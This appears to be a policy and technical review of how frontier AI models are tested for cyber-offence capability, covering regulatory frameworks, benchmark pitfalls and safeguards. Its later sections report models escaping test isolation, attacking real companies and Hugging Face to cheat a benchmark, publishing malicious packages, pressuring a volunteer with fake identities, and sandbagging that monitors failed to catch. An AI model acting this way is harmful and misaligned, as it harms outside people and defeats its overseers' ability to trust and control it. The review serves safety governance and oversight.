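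The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on lightweight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin. Third, there must be no known difference between the two models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

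This sensibly avoids repeating expensive work on, for example, a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyber-offence. The signatory must still do its own evaluation. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

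The benchmark condition becomes unreliable once both models can solve nearly every task, because equal scores then no longer show equal ability. Small gains can also accumulate across models. The Code lets signatories disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that qualifies can later serve as a reference itself. After ten successive models, each scoring one point higher than the last, the newest could be ten points above the one that outsiders tested. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to cover uncertainty, which should prevent this if signatories and the AI Office look at the whole series.

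The other exception lets a signatory go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it can't find one. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of an evaluator in its report.

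Few people have both advanced hacking skills and experience of testing AI, so without this exception a shortage of experts could block a release indefinitely. But the Code doesn't specify how much more cautious a company must be when the evaluation is missing. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help with the requirement.

### What goes to regulators and what goes to the public

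The Code's strictest reporting rules cover the Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office. The report must include all the results needed to understand the risk and explain how the signatory ran and scored each test, elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, compared the model's performance with that of humans. The signatory must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can show that a result scored as a failure was actually a refusal or a software crash.

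The public may see much less, because a signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. Some secrecy is justified, since a full record of a successful cyber test could include a working exploit. NIST accepts that developers should withhold details that would help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues do too, but suggest that auditors could still see those details.

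Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These rules set no minimum standard for the tests, so a developer could comply by accurately reporting a weak evaluation, provided it had not committed to a stronger one in its framework.

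### NIST's later guidance on benchmarks

The Code requires valid and reproducible tests. For guidance on running them, evaluators can consult AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released in January 2026. It deals with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

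One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drew on research into how reliable AI agents are. Reliability matters because agents with the same average score can have very different abilities. A score of 60% could mean that an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, or that it solves every task on 60% of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times would succeed at any task about 99% of the time with the second agent, but would never succeed at the other 40% of tasks with the first.

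Small benchmarks also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so we can't tell from this result whether the model's true success rate is above 50%. In a related publication, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models that often measure this uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 leading language models using three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. The method could also apply to cyber tests.

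A benchmark also has to suit the threat, and there may not be a ready-made one for the ransomware gang. In August 2026, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method based on the organisation's own testing objectives.

International guidance leaves out much of what a test of autonomous cyber-offence needs. The document on automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation, red-team safeguards or interpret results, so evaluators must decide for themselves what a high score means for potential targets such as hospitals. It also excludes agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for matters such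 as scaffolding and sandbox design.

### Combining capability and safety tests

A framework also has to specify which models need the expensive tests. The EU AI Act relies mainly on training compute and general capability to identify models with systemic risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposed adding a second trigger by combining capability tests with safety benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyber-attack. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, which does not represent the Commission's views.

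Vanschoren argues that a model with mediocre general scores can still be dangerous in one field, while a very capable model may not be. To control costs, Vanschoren would reserve the most demanding safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The study describes cyber benchmarks as fairly mature but also recommends human red-teaming, since skilled attackers can get around a fixed test.

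For cyber-offence, either trigger would have to be enough by itself, because a highly capable model that refuses every harmful request may do well on a safety benchmark but become dangerous if someone removes the refusals. The cost-saving rule could also miss the specialised models that motivate the proposal. A small model trained on hacking tasks might score below the general capability threshold, and its developer might describe it as an ordinary programming aid. Running a cheap cyber test on every model would reduce that risk.

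### Questions to ask about a published cyber evaluation

An outsider can't see a Model Report or a company's internal records, but can compare what a developer publishes with what each framework asks for:

- **EU Code:** Did independent evaluators test a version with minimal safeguards, and if not, which exception does the developer rely on?
- **Berkeley profile:** Did red teams test both an early version and the final one, and which risks did the developer leave unmeasured?
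- **NIST AI 800-1 draft:** Does the developer link each task to a particular attacker and harm, and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test?
- **SB 53:** Did the developer follow the method in its own published framework, and does it state what third parties did?
- **Shanghai framework:** Does the result fall below the "yellow line" that serves as an early warning, or the "red line" that marks an intolerable risk, and could refusals have lowered the score?
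- **OpenAI:** Did experts check the automated results, and did the tested version have the best tools and almost no refusals?
- **Anthropic:** Does the evidence support the company's overall argument about risk, including for attackers with more time and money than the testers had?
- **Google DeepMind:** Did the model reach the alert threshold for cyber-offence, and what did the closer assessment find?

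## How cyber-offence tests work and how their results mislead

In a cyber-offence test, testers give a model a target, some tools and a goal, then check whether it reaches the goal. The frameworks mostly leave the choice of tests to developers. The simplest tests use small artificial puzzles, while the most demanding use current software that millions of people rely on. GPT-6 Astra has taken almost every kind of test, so its results are a good guide to what each kind can establish.

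### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw. Handing in the flag shows that a contestant exploited the flaw, so a computer can mark the answers cheaply and with little dispute.

However, puzzle designers make sure that each puzzle has a solution and usually leave out most of the code that would distract from it, which is help that someone attacking a real company doesn't get.

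Many of these puzzles are now too easy for the best models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired CVE-Bench, a test based on known flaws in web applications, and its own capture-the-flag set. OpenAI had used both to judge whether a model reached the High level, but they had become saturated, meaning that top models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

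The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *PACEbench* (2025) still uses flags but hides them in real software. Of its 32 environments, 17 contain one known flaw in a web application. The others add defences or combine several flaws or machines, because a model that can exploit one flaw may be unable to link several. Pass rates on a Chinese practice platform give a rough idea of the difficulty of 15 of the 17 single flaws, ranging from 30% to 87%. All 17 have catalogue numbers from 2021 to 2024, so a recent model's training data may include explanations of how to exploit them.

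### Finding known flaws in real code

A harder test gives the model an old version of a real program and asks it to find a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 of these flaws in V8 and its Firefox counterpart, SpiderMonkey. The model has to decide where to look in a very large body of code and then produce an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 85.4% for Astra, against 79.1% for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

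Marking is harder than for a puzzle because an input can crash a program through a different flaw from the intended one. OpenAI found that the public marking software could not always trace a crash to the right source files, which limited the score any model could get. The company added a second AI agent to check each answer. After such a change, part of any improvement over an older published score may come from the new marking.

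Attackers often have only the finished program, not its source code. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what such a program does. It uses privately written programs, so no model should have seen them before. Its 262 test items come from only 19 original programs, so they cover less variety than 262 unrelated items would.

Neither benchmark tests whether the model can then take control of the machine.

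### Turning a flaw into an exploit

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as a successful exploit. They divide exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and gaining limited control of its memory, to running any code the attacker likes. The marking software checks the middle steps with new random values each time, so a model can't pass them by printing a memorised answer.

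They applied this scale to 41 known flaws in V8. In May 2026 the eight public models they tested could routinely reach the faulty code and cause a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41. A test that counted only crashes would have hidden most of that difference.

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw, because the model receives a description of the flaw and the maintainers' fix. V8 is also only one part of a browser, and an attacker who takes over the engine may still have to get past other protections.

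ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. It gives no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge must confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw. These rules make the score easier to interpret, but a model that broke in through a different flaw would get no credit, even though a real attack by that route could do just as much harm.

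### Contamination and the perfect score on ExploitBench

Less than four months after Lee and Brumley published their paper, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The scoring is fairly generous, because OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and awards full marks if the model runs its own code in any of them. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 78.5%.

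OpenAI suspected contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers to a test, or something close to them, during training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same old version of V8 and used that to run its own code. This took skill as well as memory, but the attack would not work against patched software.

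The 20 V8 flaws in OpenAI's replacement test became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on these flaws and Sol scored 5.5%.

Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two scores probably measure different things. The 39% is probably an average over repeated attempts, since OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running arbitrary code, and 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number. The original benchmark combines five attempts. Combining five attempts could raise a 39% rate to about 92% (1 − 0.61^5) if the attempts were independent, but wouldn't raise it at all if Astra failed on the same flaws every time. The newer flaws may also be harder. The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause, so it is safer to compare Astra with Sol on the same new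 flaws, where Astra's score is about seven times higher.

Astra can't have memorised the two zero-days it used in the newer test, because nobody had published them. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets modelled on software in its own systems. All but one of the flaws in these targets were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one.

Contamination makes a model look better than it is. Saturation can also mislead, by hiding how capable a model is. A score of 100% doesn't show whether Astra could also have exploited 41 much harder flaws. New tests may also become saturated quickly. OpenAI first included SRE-Bench in its September system card, and Astra already solved 99.2% of it within four attempts.

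### Attacking a simulated network

A cyber range tests whether a model can plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one of them fails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built several ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network where the institute had planted a route for models to find. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route.

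The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The institute built the range with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models started with a network connection but no login details. The institute gave them no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows machines in the research area.

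GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months the institute spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

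The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but they were in much the same position as an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a network, but only weak evidence of whether they could break into one. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks with and without that foothold separately.

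The range also had security software that worked automatically, but no person or AI system to investigate its alerts and cut the attacker off. A real company's security team may notice an attack within 15 hours. The lack of active defenders matters more because avoiding detection seems to be one of the skills that have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports that Astra succeeded every time on short tasks that simulate network attacks. On evasion tasks it succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

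In other ways, Zero Energy may be harder to attack than a real network. It had fewer ways in because it had no staff to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that many companies have. But it was also small, so the models had less to search through. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

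The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. OpenAI's own browser and operating-system exploits had not settled whether the models met this part of the threshold. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on whether a network with a faulty router and one protection missing still counts as hardened.

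### Expert-led work on hardened software

The strongest evidence comes from giving a model real, current software and having experts check the vulnerabilities it finds. A zero-day has no published answer for the model to recall, and the software has the protections its makers chose.

OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with their source code, standard research tools and web access. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. In most security research with AI, by contrast, a person points the model at promising places and stops it from wasting time.

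After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for the browser. The experts then realised the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. An automated benchmark would probably have recorded the first result as a complete success. Astra finished the operating-system exploit within 12 hours.

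When the experts asked for the second browser exploit, they gave Astra a new target but no technical help. Under a strict reading of the Critical threshold, the request might still count as intervention, but an attacker whose exploit failed against the real browser would presumably make the same request.

A bigger limitation is that OpenAI describes successes against two products but does not report how many other targets or attempts ended in failure. It also reasonably withholds the products' names, because some users may not have installed the repairs yet. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the work or estimate how often Astra would succeed.

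Irregular's results are less dramatic. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges that use current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular turned off the sandbox in one browser test, so the exploit Astra found there would not be enough to take over an ordinary browser.

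OpenAI's experts and Irregular seem to disagree about whether Astra can defeat hardened software. They may have tested different products or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and a large team of agents. The results suggest that Astra can defeat some well-protected products when it has plenty of time and computing power, but they don't show that it could defeat any product an attacker might choose.

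The table compares the two OpenAI models on the main tests. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tests count success differently.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find known flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
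| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets, nearly all through zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Meet 226 security objectives on real products | 38% | 15% |
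| CyScenarioBench | Carry out ten long attack scenarios, average success | 59% | 27% |
| Zero Energy | Take over part of a simulated company network | 11 of 11 completed runs | No successes |

Difficulty labels can also mislead. Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges and only 14% of the Easy ones, and Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and only 30% of the Medium ones. Tasks that people expect to be difficult are evidently not always difficult for a model, so a developer should be careful about feeling reassured when a model has solved only the "easier" tasks.

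### Tools, time and money

A model's score also depends on the software around it. In the standard set-up that Lee and Brumley used for every model, GPT-5.5 came close to using one V8 flaw to run its own code, but failed. It succeeded with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Lee and Brumley also coached the models during the task, which helped some and made others worse. A standard set-up is fair for comparing models, but a developer who wants to know the most a model can do has to try several set-ups.

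Testers must also decide when to stop a run. A time limit penalises models on slow servers, and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. Lee and Brumley report that under ExploitGym's original two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They therefore allow every model 300 turns. Criminals have no such limit, so a model that fails the benchmark but would have succeeded on turn 400 could still be useful to them.

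The same caution applies to Sol's failures on Zero Energy because, according to Thesis9, the institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different instructions. It also describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software or a human partner could improve them. The test measured how the models performed on their own, not how much they would help a human attacker (known as uplift).

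Making a test realistic can also make it dangerous. The AI Security Institute used to give some models internet access in cyber tests because attackers have it too, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real people and systems outside the task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which protects outsiders, but a model that can't look anything up may do worse than it would for an attacker with internet access.

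### Models that recognise a test or underperform in it

Models can pick up unintended clues from a test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some versions of Astra inferred that there was only one from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". OpenAI gave this as one reason for retiring the test. A cyber test can also leak information, for example through a file name that reveals where the flaw is.

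A clue like this raises the score, but a model that recognises a test could also sandbag, deliberately lowering its score. To check whether it would notice, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system looked for signs of sandbagging in Astra's written reasoning. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the second system flagged fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

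OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect it if Astra secretly sandbagged. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show that it can hide its ability, not that it would do so without being told to. Sandbagging can't explain Astra's high cyber scores, but it makes a low score harder to trust, because a developer can't be sure that the score reflects the model's full ability.

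### What failures show, and what "cannot rule out" means

Even an honest failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model attacks a cyber range 20 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 14% of the time, but not that it never succeeds.

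Now suppose the true rate is 5%. Such a model would fail all 20 attempts about 36% of the time (0.95^20), so the testers could easily miss its ability. An attacker who could afford 50 attempts would have a much better chance of seeing it. The probability of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 an attempt. At that price, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400, which many criminal groups could afford. To lower the upper limit on its success rate from 14% to 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000.

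Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. A model that lacks a skill the attack requires will fail the fiftieth time for the same reason as the first, and 92% is then far too high. In a real network, an early failure may also alert the defenders. An attacker can avoid this by trying 50 different companies once each, although some will be easier to break into than others.

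This is why "cannot rule out" is a different finding from "has". OpenAI had strong preliminary results when it used the first phrase about Astra in August, but the phrase means only that the tests so far have not shown the model to be below the threshold. It would be equally true of a model that had failed 20 times, or one that nobody had tested. OpenAI's later rating of Astra as Critical was a stronger claim that needed positive evidence, such as the working browser exploit.

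A single confirmed success shows that a model can do something, although not how reliably. Repeated failures can't prove that it can't, but if the tests are run in good conditions, they can make a developer more confident that the model is below a threshold. That confidence applies only to the targets, tools and budgets the developer has tried.

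## Safeguards during testing, internal use and release

To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off its safeguards and tell it to break into something. The model therefore has the fewest restrictions when its developer knows least about it. Once staff start using it internally, someone may steal it, or it may act outside its instructions while it has access to the company's systems. Release adds a great many users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

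The table shows the safeguards that five of the documents set out for each stage. "Structured access" means offering a model only through a service that the developer controls.

| Document | Testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out | A security goal for the weights, and measures that meet it | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack |
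| NIST AI 800-1 draft | Avoid doing harm by measuring dangerous activities | Protect the weights, and adjust or halt development if the risk of theft rises | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, with evidence that they work |
| Barrett and colleagues | Increase a model's scale in steps | Risk controls throughout the model's life | Structured access or staged release |
| SB 53 | No separate rule | Describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages risk from internal use | Describe the safeguards |
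| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development for a Critical model | A High security standard from the High level upwards | Safeguards before releasing a High or Critical model |

### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models under cyber evaluation had reached real systems outside the test.

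| Models involved | Who ran the test environment | Was internet access intended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in the Hugging Face case | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's, in four incidents | Irregular | No |
| Meta's | Irregular | No |
| Google's | Irregular | No |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in a UK government test | AI Security Institute | Yes |

The Hugging Face case was the only one in which the models had to get past working isolation controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The models were trying to cheat on ExploitGym by finding the answers elsewhere.

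OpenAI found several faults in its own conduct. It ran these evaluations without the safeguards it applies to its customers' models. It monitored models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed.

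The test made matters worse by including 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the marking software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

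Irregular's test environment had a simpler fault, an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In each case, the prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

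The same problem affected Irregular's other customers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. CTV News reported that Meta blamed its own case on the tester's misconfiguration. Google's case, in May, involved three companies. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company.

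Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents, so the two accounts are not fully consistent. Irregular says it noticed the incidents so late because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because ordinary security monitors are of little use in a hacking test, where they flag nearly everything the model is supposed to do.

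The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because a person was alert. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

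### Faulty set-up or faulty behaviour

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that it blamed the set-up much more than the model's conduct. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value.

Anthropic had revised its view by September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how the company restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

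If the open connection was the whole problem, closing it is enough, but if the model will also attack systems it has good reason to think are real, the developer needs safeguards that still work when the isolation fails. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now treats isolation as one of several safeguards.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier (a smaller program that sorts activity into permitted and forbidden) that blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

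- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Check that each task has a solution.
- State in the prompt what the model may and may not attack.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

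Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "you have no internet access". A false description gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction still applies if Claude turns out to have internet access.

The rule about solvable tasks is sensible but conflicts with some of the most informative tests. For example, nobody can confirm beforehand that a fully patched browser contains a flaw. Testers could reduce the danger by accepting "no flaw found" as an answer. OpenAI has started to do something similar in training by rewarding models that recognise an impossible task and stop.

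OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The AI Security Institute will require testers to justify internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

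These changes make the tests less realistic, so a sealed test may underestimate a model's capabilities. That is a reason to allow for a possible underestimate when interpreting the score, and perhaps to run a few closely supervised tests with limited access. It hardly justifies leaving the connection open in thousands of unattended runs.

### Whether any framework had treated the test as a hazard

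In a draft, NIST asks developers to measure misuse risk while "avoiding harm from measuring dangerous activities", and warns that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical. Its examples are making a volatile substance, producing sexual images of real people without their consent, and harming real people. In the first two, the tester causes the harm by choosing a dangerous task. The draft does not cover accidents, such as a model's unintended escape.

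The EU Code calls for sandboxes around models as one of its measures to protect a model's weights from insiders, including the model itself. Such a sandbox might also protect outside companies, but a test environment that holds no weights could satisfy the rule and still have an open internet connection, as Irregular's did.

OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skill and long-range autonomy could get past sandboxing. But the framework's cyber rules required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not put any model at that level by July 2026.

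The larger problem is that the frameworks' testing rules help to create the danger, because most call for testing models with few safeguards and the best tools. This is the right way to measure capability, but every improvement in testing makes the tested model more dangerous, and the frameworks have no equally detailed rules for containing it. A letter to Meta from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) makes a similar point about running unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even if only for testing.

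Before the July incidents, outside testing had raised a different security concern, that evaluators might leak or misuse what a developer showed them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends shared controls based on principles such as "least privilege", which means giving each party only the access it needs. Applying that principle to the model as well as its testers would rule out internet access for a task that did not need it.

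### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and account checks, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Every safeguard at release therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

In Objective 3 of its draft, NIST asks developers to consider who might want to steal a model's weights, including employees working with outsiders, and how skilled they are. It suggests protections such as limiting staff access, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and blocking large data transfers. NIST says a developer whose safety plan relies on keeping a model confidential should build the model only if the risk of theft has been reduced enough. If that risk later rises, the developer should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

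NIST adds in Appendix E.3 that securing model weights matters especially for cyber-offence, because the people who most want a hacking model are good at breaking into companies. A state hacking group already has the skills to steal a model, while a gang hoping to misuse a biology model may not know how.

The EU Code lets each signatory choose its level of protection by setting a security goal that states which attackers its measures must keep out. The goal must cover at least outside groups not backed by a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. This minimum does not name states. A company with a model like Astra could hardly claim not to expect attacks from them, but the Code leaves it to the company to say so. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

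OpenAI's High security standard includes limited access, layered defences, monitoring and outside audits. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical capability levels. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of security.

Developers' actions show more clearly what such security involves. From April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to its weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) also deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it.

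### When the model is the insider

During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Security rules written for dishonest employees and outside hackers now also have to cover the company's own agents.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The EU Code covers risk from internal use under loss of control and in its rules on insiders. The NIST draft mostly leaves it out.

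The developers' main safeguards are training a model to stay within limits, checking its behaviour before staff may use it, restricting what it can access, and monitoring what it does. OpenAI now does not allow internal use of models like Astra until they pass an alignment evaluation. It also monitors all their activity, including their written reasoning.

Newer models behave better in the developers' tests. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulated re-creation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated,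 so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

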